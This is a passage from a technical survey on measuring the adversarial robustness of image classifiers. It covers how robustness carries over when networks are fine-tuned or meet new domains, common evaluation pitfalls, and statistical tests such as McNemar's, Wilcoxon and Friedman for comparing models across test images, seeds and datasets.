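Shafahi and colleagues tried to prevent this loss by penalising changes to the features. Their method adapts Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one:

loss = classification loss + λ · (distance between the new features and the source network's features)

With a very small λ, a network adapted from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 reached 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% robust accuracy. With λ = 0.005, it reached 79.35% clean accuracy and 17.61% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy at λ = 0.005 was seven points higher than when training only the last layer, and robust accuracy was almost the same.

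The CARTL method changes both stages of training. During adversarial training on the source, it penalises differences between the features of an image and those of its attacked version. During retraining, it limits how much each layer can magnify the differences that remain. Without such a limit, ten layers that each double a difference would make it 1,024 times as large. For a layer with weights W, the method uses:

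new weights = β · W / σ(W)

Here σ(W) is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input, and β is at most 1. This step needs no adversarial examples from the target dataset.

The table compares CARTL with plain retraining of the same six blocks. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Source and target | Plain, clean | Plain, robust | CARTL, clean | CARTL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
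| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 92.83% | 17.64% | 93.96% | 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 80.40% | 30.25% | 83.07% | 47.34% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.86% | 11.52% | 94.76% | 21.65% |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 93.91% | 6.08% | 94.07% | 15.26% |

Robust accuracy improved in every case with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but it was still low on SVHN. CARTL's best result there was 22.21%, well below the 33.63% that other researchers reached under AutoAttack at 12/255, even though the attack used to test CARTL had a smaller budget and was probably weaker.

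Inherited robustness helps more when the target dataset is small. Shafahi and colleagues adapted a robust ImageNet network to subsets of CIFAR-100. With very few images per class, retraining the last layer on ordinary images gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or retraining on adversarial examples. With more images, retraining on adversarial examples gave the most robust networks, but it took about three times as long.

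### Forty pretrained networks on six datasets

Most of these experiments used ResNets and a few pairs of datasets. In 2025, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 pretrained networks with 5 million to 90 million parameters. Only five had been adversarially trained before adaptation. The study then trained all 40 on adversarial examples from the target dataset, so it tests which starting point is best for learning robustness, not how much robustness survives ordinary retraining.

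The researchers retrained each network in three ways with each of two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES). They did this on six datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, land use and general objects, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Each dataset had between 1,020 and 6,922 training images.

They took 7,200 accuracy measurements of five kinds: on clean images, under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on images with common faults such as blur or snow. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) A configuration's sum score is the total of its 30 accuracies, so it can't exceed 30. The table lists the top-ranked network for each kind of retraining.

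| Retraining | Top-ranked network | Earlier training | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 50 passes over the data | ConvNeXt-Base | Ordinary, on ImageNet-22k | 19.79 |
| Whole network, 5 passes | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Adversarial, on ImageNet | 6.07 |
| Last layer only, 50 passes | DeiT-Small | Adversarial, on ImageNet | 9.13 |

Networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places whenever retraining was short or limited to the last layer. When the whole network was retrained for 50 passes, the best of them ranked ninth. Long adversarial retraining can evidently make a network robust even if it wasn't at the start, and the size and variety of its original training data then seem to matter more.

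Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets after the longer retraining, although transformers hold the highest reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These results don't conflict, because the CIFAR transformers learned from very large numbers of synthetic images, while the retrained networks had a few thousand photographs at most.

The researchers also report that changing the loss can help a network that already has adversarial pretraining. All five such networks had used ordinary adversarial training, and on five of the six datasets the best result came from switching to TRADES. The reported p-value is 0.041, but if each loss were equally likely to give the better result on each dataset, TRADES would do so on five or more of the six about 11% of the time. The average scores with and without a switch also did not differ significantly.

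### How the study ranked networks

The main ranking used Borda scores, a method borrowed from elections. Each pairing of a dataset with a measure gives one ranking of the 80 combinations of network and loss. A combination gets 79 points for first place in a ranking, 78 for second, and so on. With 30 rankings, the maximum is 2,370. The winner after 50 passes had 2,281, an average rank of about fourth.

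Borda scores prevent an easy dataset from dominating the total, but they ignore the size of each lead. After five passes, one transformer ranked 14th by Borda score and 72nd by sum score. Its 30 accuracies added up to 0.74, while random guessing would give about 0.55. Its high Borda rank came from small differences between networks that had barely learned the task.

Both scores include clean accuracy and accuracy on blurred or otherwise degraded images, so neither measures adversarial robustness alone. Someone interested only in adversarial attacks would need to rank the networks again using the attack results.

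### Robustness on unseen domains

A deployed network may receive a new kind of image before anyone can retrain it. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. In the PACS dataset, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes.

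All networks began with ordinary ImageNet training and then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over four runs, with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 2/255. CAMELYON17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from different locations.

| Dataset | Seen domains, clean | Seen domains, robust | Unseen domain, clean | Unseen domain, robust |
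|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83% | 76.00% | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| OfficeHome | 72.04% | 52.32% | 52.19% | 34.03% |
| VLCS | 79.70% | 58.76% | 69.15% | 47.12% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62% | 52.85% | 27.53% | 3.96% |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.31% | 83.33% | 91.41% | 61.04% |

On PACS, robust accuracy fell by 19 points and clean accuracy fell by almost as much. The network was worse at recognising the new images, but it kept most of its correct answers under attack. On CAMELYON17, robust accuracy fell by 22 points and clean accuracy by only four, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the problem. On TerraIncognita, the network lost both its accuracy and nearly all its robustness.

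Networks that were more robust on the seen domains were also more robust on the unseen one. TRADES raised robust accuracy on both seen and unseen domains for all five datasets. But adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy on unseen domains. On PACS, an ordinary network scored 80.24% on the unseen domain, compared with 75.29% for the adversarially trained network in the table. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with the gains other researchers found from robust source networks, and point out that those researchers could retrain their networks on the target data.

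Visual similarity poorly predicted how well robustness carried over. Alhamoud and colleagues also certified how large a change each network could withstand. Among the PACS domains, photographs were the least similar to the other three by FID, but for two kinds of change, shifting and rescaling the image, the networks were certified to withstand larger changes on average on unseen photographs than on the domains used for training. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs may have helped.

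A single unseen domain also tests only one degree of change. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to MNIST in ten steps, without any adversarial attack. The networks that did best at the fourth step lost more than 10% of their accuracy at the fifth. Evaluators could similarly test adversarial robustness at several degrees of blur or darkness.

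### Allowing for the difficulty of the target

Shafahi and colleagues adapted a robust ImageNet network to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was about 27% on ImageNet before adaptation and 22.66% on CIFAR-10 afterward, and they concluded that it had kept most of its robustness. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so an equally robust network should score higher on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11%, more than twice the adapted network's score.

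The number of classes affected another of their comparisons. They divided CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, trained a source network on one set and retrained its last layer for each set. The two resulting networks averaged 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, close to the 59.87% and 22.76% of a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. But each adapted network classified images into only 50 classes, which is easier than classifying them into 100.

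Comparing the adapted network with one adversarially trained from scratch on the target dataset controls for the target's difficulty. Both networks should use the same architecture, classes, image size and budget, and be tested with the same attack. *CARTL* and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* don't include this control, so they can compare ways of adapting a network but can't show how much robustness is lost by adapting a network instead of training it from scratch on the target.

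A study should also compare the robustness curves of the adapted network and the one trained from scratch, to check whether the gap between them depends on the chosen perturbation budget ε.

### Allowing for clean accuracy

Suppose one network has 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, and another has 90% and 45%. The second has the higher robust accuracy. The order reverses if the evaluator asks what share of its correct answers each network keeps under attack:

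share kept = robust accuracy / clean accuracy

40 / 60 = 67%, and 45 / 90 = 50%

The same reversal occurs in Shafahi and colleagues' results. The network adapted from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 had higher robust accuracy (17.70%) than the one adapted from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (11.63%). But the second network kept more of its correct answers under attack, 28% compared with 25% for the first. It also reached 51% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training on its target dataset, while the first reached only 39%.

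Robust accuracy is the better measure when the goal is to get as many correct answers as possible under attack. The share of correct answers that a network keeps under attack better measures the damage the attack does, but it can make a poor classifier look good. For example, a network that is right only on very easy images might have 10% clean accuracy and 9% robust accuracy, so it would keep 90% of its correct answers.

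Higher clean accuracy can account for part of a gain in robust accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues used a strong LwF penalty, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 17.70% to 18.62%, but they noted that clean accuracy also rose, from 72.05% to 73.39%. If the share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack had stayed the same, robust accuracy would still have reached 18.03%, so roughly a third of the gain came from higher clean accuracy.

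To control for differences in clean accuracy, a study can report both clean and robust accuracy and compare methods at similar levels of clean accuracy. *CARTL* does this by plotting one against the other. At about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, its method's robust accuracy was roughly 28 points higher than that of LwF, which had almost no robustness left.

### Enlarging 32-pixel images

ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so researchers enlarge CIFAR images from 32 × 32 to that size. The enlarged images have 49 times as many pixels. An attack's result can depend on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged.

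Suppose enlargement turns each pixel into a 7 × 7 block of copies. An attacker who acts before enlargement has to change all 49 copies in the same way, while one who acts afterwards can change each copy separately. With the same L∞ budget of 8/255, the later attacker can make every change that the earlier one can, and many more. Robust accuracy therefore can't be higher when the attack comes after enlargement, and it may be much lower.

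With an L2 budget, attacking an image after enlarging it can instead make the test easier for the network. Copying a change 49 times makes its L2 length seven times as large, so if the copies change together, a budget of 0.5 on the enlarged image is equivalent to about 0.07 on the original.

An evaluation can control for input size by attacking the original 32 × 32 image and treating enlargement as the network's first layer, so that gradients pass back through it to the original pixels. Networks with small and large inputs then face the same attacker. When Shafahi and colleagues compared their adapted network with one adversarially trained from scratch, they also had the second network enlarge its images to 224 × 224, so that both had the same capacity and input size.

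### Overlap, tuning and weak attacks

Robustness may appear to carry over well because the source and target share classes or even images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with two sets of 50 classes, robust accuracy was 25.16% when the target classes matched the source classes and 15.86% when they differed. The two sets may not be equally difficult, so a fuller test would also swap their roles and average the results. Separating the classes doesn't rule out duplicate images, so researchers also need to search for these. Stanford Dogs is an extreme case, because its images come from ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet network's score of 88.39% on Stanford Dogs is weak evidence of how it would do on new photographs of dogs.

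Small choices during retraining can change the result as much as a new method does. Batch normalisation keeps running averages of a layer's outputs, and these can change even in layers whose weights are frozen. In the CIFAR-10 to SVHN test with six retrained blocks, *CARTL* reports 3.88% robust accuracy when the averages in the frozen layers were updated on SVHN and 9.22% when they stayed fixed. Freezing the batch normalisation weights in the retrained blocks as well raised robust accuracy to 11.52%. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point overall.

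A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning effort, which can mean equal computing time or an equal number of trials. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* allowed 140 minutes of computing to tune each configuration, enough to try more settings on small networks than on large ones. An equal number of trials would have given the large networks more computing time. Repeating the final training with several random seeds, as Utrera and colleagues and Alhamoud and colleagues did, then shows how much of a difference could be due to chance.

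Weak attacks can make robustness appear to transfer from a source network that had none. Shafahi and colleagues trained a small network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-100, using frozen features from an ordinary ImageNet network as its input. Its accuracy was 6.61% under 20 steps of PGD. They suspected vanishing gradients, and an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which avoids this problem, reduced accuracy to zero.

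Including an ordinary source in every transfer test helps catch such failures. If it is retrained on ordinary images, its robust accuracy should be close to zero, so a clearly higher score suggests that the attack is too weak. AutoAttack reduces the risk further, but *A Guide to Robust Generalization* appears to have rotated its four attacks across the test images, using only one on each. The study's robust accuracies are therefore probably higher than a full AutoAttack run would give, and some networks' scores may be inflated more than others.

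## Comparing two models on the same test images

The robust accuracies of competing models often differ by less than a percentage point. When Croce and colleagues listed RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, eight consecutive entries had robust accuracies between 52.84% and 53.74%. Those eight might have ranked differently on another set of test images. Statistical tests estimate how likely it is that chance alone would produce a gap of a given size.

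### What makes the comparison paired

For each test image, an evaluator records whether each model classifies it correctly under every attack. Testing two models on the same 10,000 images gives 10,000 pairs of outcomes. A paired test uses these pairs, so it accounts for some images being hard for both models.

Both models are tested on the same original images but usually on different attacked versions, because a white-box attack uses each model's own gradients. APGD may fool one model on an image where only Square Attack fools the other. The pairing is still valid, because robust accuracy depends on whether any allowed change to the original image fools the model.

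Only a transfer test can give both models identical attacked images, but its result then depends on the source model. Croce and colleagues made PGD and FGSM examples on each network in their collection and tried them on all the others. Transfer was weakest from robust networks to ordinary ones, so a test that used only a robust source could make an ordinary network look better than an adversarially trained one. (On ImageNet, with a larger budget, Awad and colleagues found that transfer was weakest in the opposite direction.)

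### Sampling error of a single score

The test images are a sample from a much larger supply of similar images. The standard error is the typical difference between a model's score on the sample and its score on the whole supply. For a score p on n images:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table applies this to a robust accuracy of 71%.

| Images attacked | Standard error | Score ± two standard errors |
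|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 points | 70.1% to 71.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 68.1% to 73.9% |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 61.9% to 80.1% |

Many papers attack only 1,000 images to save computation, then compare the score with a published one for all 10,000. Suppose the published score is 71% and the new model is an exact copy of the old one. On a random 1,000 of the same images, the copy's score would differ from 71% by at least one percentage point about 46% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by attacking the published model on the same 1,000 images and comparing the two models' results image by image, though this still provides much less evidence than the full test set.

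### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. It sorts the test images into four groups:

| | Model B correct | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A correct** | both correct | b |
| **Model A wrong** | c | both wrong |

Images that both models get right add equally to both scores, and images that both get wrong add nothing to either. The gap between the models therefore comes entirely from the discordant images, which exactly one model gets right:

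accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (b − c) / n

If the models are equally robust on the whole supply of images, a discordant image is as likely to favour A as B. The count b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact form of the test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × [ sum over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c of C(b + c, k) ] / 2^(b + c)

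Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of b + c. If nine of ten discordant images favour A, the sum is 1 + 10 = 11, and p = 22/1,024, or about 0.02. Two equally robust models would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. (If b = c, p is simply 1.)

For larger counts, a normal curve approximates the coin tosses. The number of heads has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2, so the distance of b from its mean, in standard deviations, is:

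z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Squaring this gives the chi-square form, which has one degree of freedom:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses a version that subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring it, because the counts are whole numbers.

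The choice between the chi-square and exact forms of McNemar's test can decide whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. In an example from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), 16 of 161 cancer patients reached complete response during a treatment and six others lost theirs. The chi-square form gives p = 0.033 and the exact form gives p = 0.053.

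Fagerland and colleagues also calculated the false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% threshold. The exact form's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The chi-square form's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5%.

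### The same gap with different evidence

Suppose model A scores 71.3% and model B 71.0% on 10,000 images, a gap of 30 images. The table gives two sets of discordant counts that would produce this gap.

| Only A correct | Only B correct | χ² | p, chi-square | p, exact | p, mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 300 | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 30 | 10.0 | 0.0016 | 0.0021 | 0.0015 |

With 630 discordant images, chance would often produce a lead of 30. With 90, it rarely would. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.2 to 0.8 points in the first row and from 0.1 to 0.5 points in the second. (The p-value of 0.23 doesn't establish that the two models are equally robust.)

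An unpaired test for the difference between two proportions uses only the two scores:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the average of the two scores. In both cases z is 0.47 and the p-value is 0.64, so the test misses the difference in the second row. Its formula assumes that the models fail independently of each other, in which case there would be about 4,105 discordant images. Putting that number into McNemar's formula gives the same z of 0.47.

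Dietterich found that the unpaired test can also produce too many false positives. This happened when he simulated pairs of equally accurate models that were each better on a different half of the images, and so disagreed more often than independent models would. In his experiments with real learning algorithms, the test's false-positive rate was acceptable, but it missed many real differences.

McNemar's test requires each model's outcome on every image, which leaderboards and most papers leave out. Publishing a file of 10,000 zeros and ones with each model would provide these outcomes.

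Readers can sometimes reach a conclusion from the scores alone. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% on CIFAR-10 is 126 images ahead of the 73.71% entry that leads RobustBench. If the two networks failed independently, the p-value would be 0.04. Networks tend to fail on the same hard images, so there are probably fewer images that only one network gets right than independence implies, and the true p-value is probably smaller. The 1.4-point lead on CIFAR-100 gives almost the same result. The choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain either lead, assuming that AutoAttack is equally effective against both networks.

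### Two trained models or two training methods

McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. This suits someone choosing which network to install, but most robustness papers claim that one training method is better than another, which Dietterich treats as a separate question. The result of a training run depends on the training images and on random choices such as the starting weights, and a single run per method can't show how much either matters. Dietterich advises using McNemar's test to compare methods only if this variation is likely to be small.

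For methods that are cheap enough to run ten times, Dietterich proposes the 5×2 cv test:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train both methods on each half and test them on the other. This gives two differences in error rate, with a variance s².
3. Repeat with four more random splits.
4. Divide the very first difference, d, by the square root of the average variance:

t = d / √( (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5 )

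Under the hypothesis of no difference, t approximately follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's in his experiments.

Repeatedly training on half the data suits adversarial training poorly, partly because of the compute it takes. The result also applies to the full dataset only if the gap between methods changes slowly with the amount of data, and one method may perform better than another when images are scarce. Robustness researchers usually keep the standard split between training and test images and repeat the training with different random seeds. This measures how much the results vary with the seed, but not with the choice of training images.

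### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST in the ordinary way, changing only the seed. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. This program tries to prove that no change to an image within a set L∞ distance can alter the network's prediction.

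| L∞ budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, while certified robustness differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The papers' largest reported improvements ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, all smaller than the standard deviation of certified robustness on MNIST.

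They checked whether the differences between seeds came from the choice of images by comparing each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the last 50. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce networks that were easier to certify. They repeated the experiment with photographs of the Martian surface, in which the network had to detect frost. The standard deviation was up to 11.8 points and the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a seed that did well on one half of the images often had no advantage on the other half.

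These results are a good reason to report several seeds, but the 28.9 points are not a general estimate of seed variation. Le and Cao chose budgets over which certified robustness falls from high to low. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean drops by about 30 points for every 0.001, so a network that is robust to changes only 0.001 larger than average would score about 30 points higher. The budgets are also about a fortieth of the usual 0.3 for MNIST, and the networks had no training for robustness, unlike those in the papers Le and Cao surveyed. The stopping rule kept the clean accuracies close together, which makes the contrast with certified robustness look larger. An image also counts as certified only if the program finishes its proof in time, so some seeds may have produced networks that were harder to analyse but no less robust.

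### Seed variation in adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks vary much less under attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs each of ordinary adversarial training and its own variant, ADR. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of a method for datasets whose classes differ greatly in size. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports four runs of SNAP, an addition to adversarial training meant to make networks robust under several norms. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports three seeds each for fast methods such as N-FGSM and lᵖ-FGSM.

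| Method | Dataset | Runs | Attack | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 5 | PGD, 100 steps | 52.6% | 0.18 points |
| ADR | CIFAR-10 | 5 | PGD, 100 steps | 54.91% | 0.13 points |
| Long-tailed self-distillation | CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 5 | PGD | 22.31% | 0.15 points |
| PGD training with SNAP | CIFAR-10 | 4 | L∞ attack at 0.03 | 43.1% | 0.61 points |
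| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 3 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | 41.65% | 0.45 points |
| lᵖ-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 3 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | 42.43% | 0.58 points |

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found a similar spread, 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, for attacks limited to changing a few pixels. These estimates are rough, because with only three runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

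With a spread of 0.18 points between runs, two runs of the same method would differ by 0.3 points or more about a quarter of the time. In the example with 60 and 30 discordant images, McNemar's test gives strong evidence that network A is more robust than network B. But if each network came from a single run, a 0.3-point gap is weak evidence that A's training method is better.

The 2.3-point gain from ADR is far outside the variation between runs, but that variation could explain the 0.78-point lead of lᵖ-FGSM over N-FGSM. If the reported ± values are standard deviations, a t-test on three runs of each method gives a p-value of about 0.14 for this lead.

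Readers also need to check what a paper's "seeds" changed. Talluri gives uncertainty estimates over five seeds for ten RobustBench networks, but these seeds changed only the attacks' starting points and, for one measure, the sample of images, without retraining the networks. Attack seeds alone can noticeably affect results. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports repeating an attack with three seeds on eleven fixed models, with a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points in a single model's accuracy.

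### A rank-sum test over ten seeds

A comparison of two training methods can treat each run's robust accuracy as one observation and apply the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test pools the scores from both methods, ranks them, and checks whether one method's scores tend to rank higher than the other's. An unpaired test is appropriate here because the runs of one method are not matched to runs of the other.

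Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, used this test for a method that gradually raises the perturbation budget during training. They evaluated it over ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and compared it with two networks from RobustBench, all of them ResNet-18s. Against the network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, the results were:

| Attack | New method, mean | RobustBench network, mean | p |
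|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 76.35% | 76.34% | 0.59 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 55.36% | 57.47% | 0.0002 |

The L2 difference of 0.01 points corresponds to one test image. Under the L∞ attack, the new method did worse by 2.1 points. When all ten scores in one group are lower than all ten in the other, the normal approximation to the test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, regardless of the size of the gap.

However, the RobustBench network was already trained, so its scores all come from one training run and could vary only through the evaluation. Counting them as separate observations exaggerates the evidence about the method that produced the network. The test can show that the new method's networks tend to be less robust than this particular network under the L∞ attack. To compare the two methods, Guo and colleagues would have had to train the older one several times as well.

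Both methods also need enough runs. With three runs each, an exact two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every score of one method beats every score of the other. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.03 with four runs each and 0.008 with five. A t-test can give smaller p-values with three runs, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

Testing every run on the same images reduces noise in the comparison, but the rank-sum test then doesn't measure how the result would change with other images. Dietterich describes an analysis of variance that accounts for variation between runs and between images, with separate terms for the method, the training set and each test image.

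### What no p-value covers

All these tests assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If an attack is too weak for one of the models, a low p-value shows only that the attack failed more often on that model. With APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone, the Neural Level Sets network scored 35 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. McNemar's z for that difference would be at least 40, far beyond any usual threshold, but under all four attacks together the Neural Level Sets network scored four points lower. Using more test images would have increased the apparent evidence for the wrong conclusion.

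Repeating the training with different seeds doesn't help either. The lᵖ-FGSM networks scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of about 15 times the standard deviation across seeds.

A weak attack distorts the comparison most when it affects the two models differently. Adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points, while better attacks lowered that of the MeanSparse networks by two to three points. Adaptive attacks on any unusual network should therefore come before the statistical test.

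Near-copies of training images can mislead a test as well, by adding discordant images that favour whichever network has memorised more.

Choosing the best of many runs on the test set also makes p-values too small. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten will score about 0.8 points above the method's mean on average. Using McNemar's test to compare that run with a competitor's only run would often produce a "significant" lead for a method that is no better. Le and Cao warn that picking the best seed after verification amounts to tuning on the test set, and their results on Martian images show that the advantage may disappear on other images. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the run on separate validation images and using the test set once.

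Researchers who have to report many comparisons can apply a stricter significance threshold. Talluri ran 21 tests and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0024. The example with 60 and 30 discordant images would just pass this threshold. The correction works only if researchers count every comparison they tried, including those they left out of the paper.

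## Ranking models across datasets when scores tie

McNemar's test compares two models on the images of one dataset. To claim that one model is more robust in general, researchers need results on several datasets, and each dataset then gives only one robust accuracy per model. Most robustness studies use five or fewer datasets, and all the models may score the same on an easy one.

The table gives invented robust accuracies for three models. A "tie" below means equal scores as reported, unless the text says otherwise.

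| Dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| SVHN | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 54% | 50% |

A has the highest average at 72.75%, followed by 72.0% and 69.25% for the other two. An average can't show whether a lead is consistent across datasets or comes from one dataset with unusually wide gaps. Rank-based tests address this problem.

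### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two models

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that the first model won, and separately those that the second won.
4. Work out how often chance would make the smaller sum this low.

If neither model is better in general, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With n datasets there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. A model that wins everywhere leaves its rival with a sum of zero, and only two patterns do that (all wins or all losses), so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is:

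p = 2 / 2ⁿ

| Datasets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |

In a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, four datasets can never give a p-value below 0.125, however large the gaps between two models are. Even a model that wins on all five of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 doesn't reach the 0.05 threshold. With six datasets, it must win on all six. With seven, it can lose on one, provided that the loss is one of the two smallest differences (p ≤ 0.047).

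A one-sided test halves these values, so five wins would pass. But it is valid only if, before seeing any results, the researcher decided to ignore the possibility that the new model is worse.

The sign test is simpler than the signed-rank test because it only counts wins, and its smallest possible p-values are the same. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, note that the signed-rank test is more powerful but assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre. A defence that gains 20 points on one dataset and loses a little on the others would make that assumption doubtful.

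### Three ways to treat a zero difference

A and C tie on MNIST, and a difference of zero has no sign. Statisticians have three ways of dealing with this:

- Drop the zeros before ranking, as Frank Wilcoxon did in his original test.
- Rank the zeros with the other differences, then discard their ranks. John Pratt proposed this in 1959.
- Rank the zeros with the others and give half of their ranks to each model.

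The choice can matter. Suppose we compare two models on ten datasets. They tie on two, the second model scores higher on the two with the smallest non-zero differences, and the first scores higher on the other six.

| Treatment | Rank sum, first model | Rank sum, second model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 33 | 3 | 0.039 |
| Pratt | 45 | 7 | 0.055 |
| Splitting | 46.5 | 8.5 | 0.053 |

(The last p-value uses a normal approximation.) Dropping the zeros gives the second model's wins ranks 1 and 2. Under Pratt's method, the zeros occupy those ranks, so the wins get ranks 3 and 4 and count for relatively more. Dropping the zeros also discards the two results that most suggest the models are alike. The three treatments can give p-values on either side of 0.05, so a paper should state which one it used.

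Dropping the MNIST tie between A and C leaves three datasets. C loses to A on all three, yet the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.25. Pratt's method for handling ties gives the same p-value.

### The Friedman test for three or more models

The Friedman test checks whether any of the models differ. It replaces each dataset's scores with ranks, where 1 is best and tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

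| Dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.375 | 1.875 | 2.75 |

Because the test uses only the order of the models within each dataset, a 5-point gap on SVHN doesn't need to mean the same as a 5-point gap on CIFAR-10. With N datasets, k models and average ranks R, the statistic is:

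χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4 ]

The squared average ranks add up to 12.97, so χ² = 4 × (12.97 − 12) = 3.88. If the models are equally good, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.14.

That formula assumes that the ranks on every dataset are 1, 2 and 3. Tied ranks vary less, so the uncorrected statistic is too small. The correction divides it by:

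1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(k³ − k))

where t is the number of models sharing a score. The three-way tie on MNIST contributes 27 − 3 = 24, and the two-way tie on SVHN contributes 8 − 2 = 6. The divisor is 1 − 30/96 = 0.6875, and the corrected statistic is 5.64, with p ≈ 0.06.

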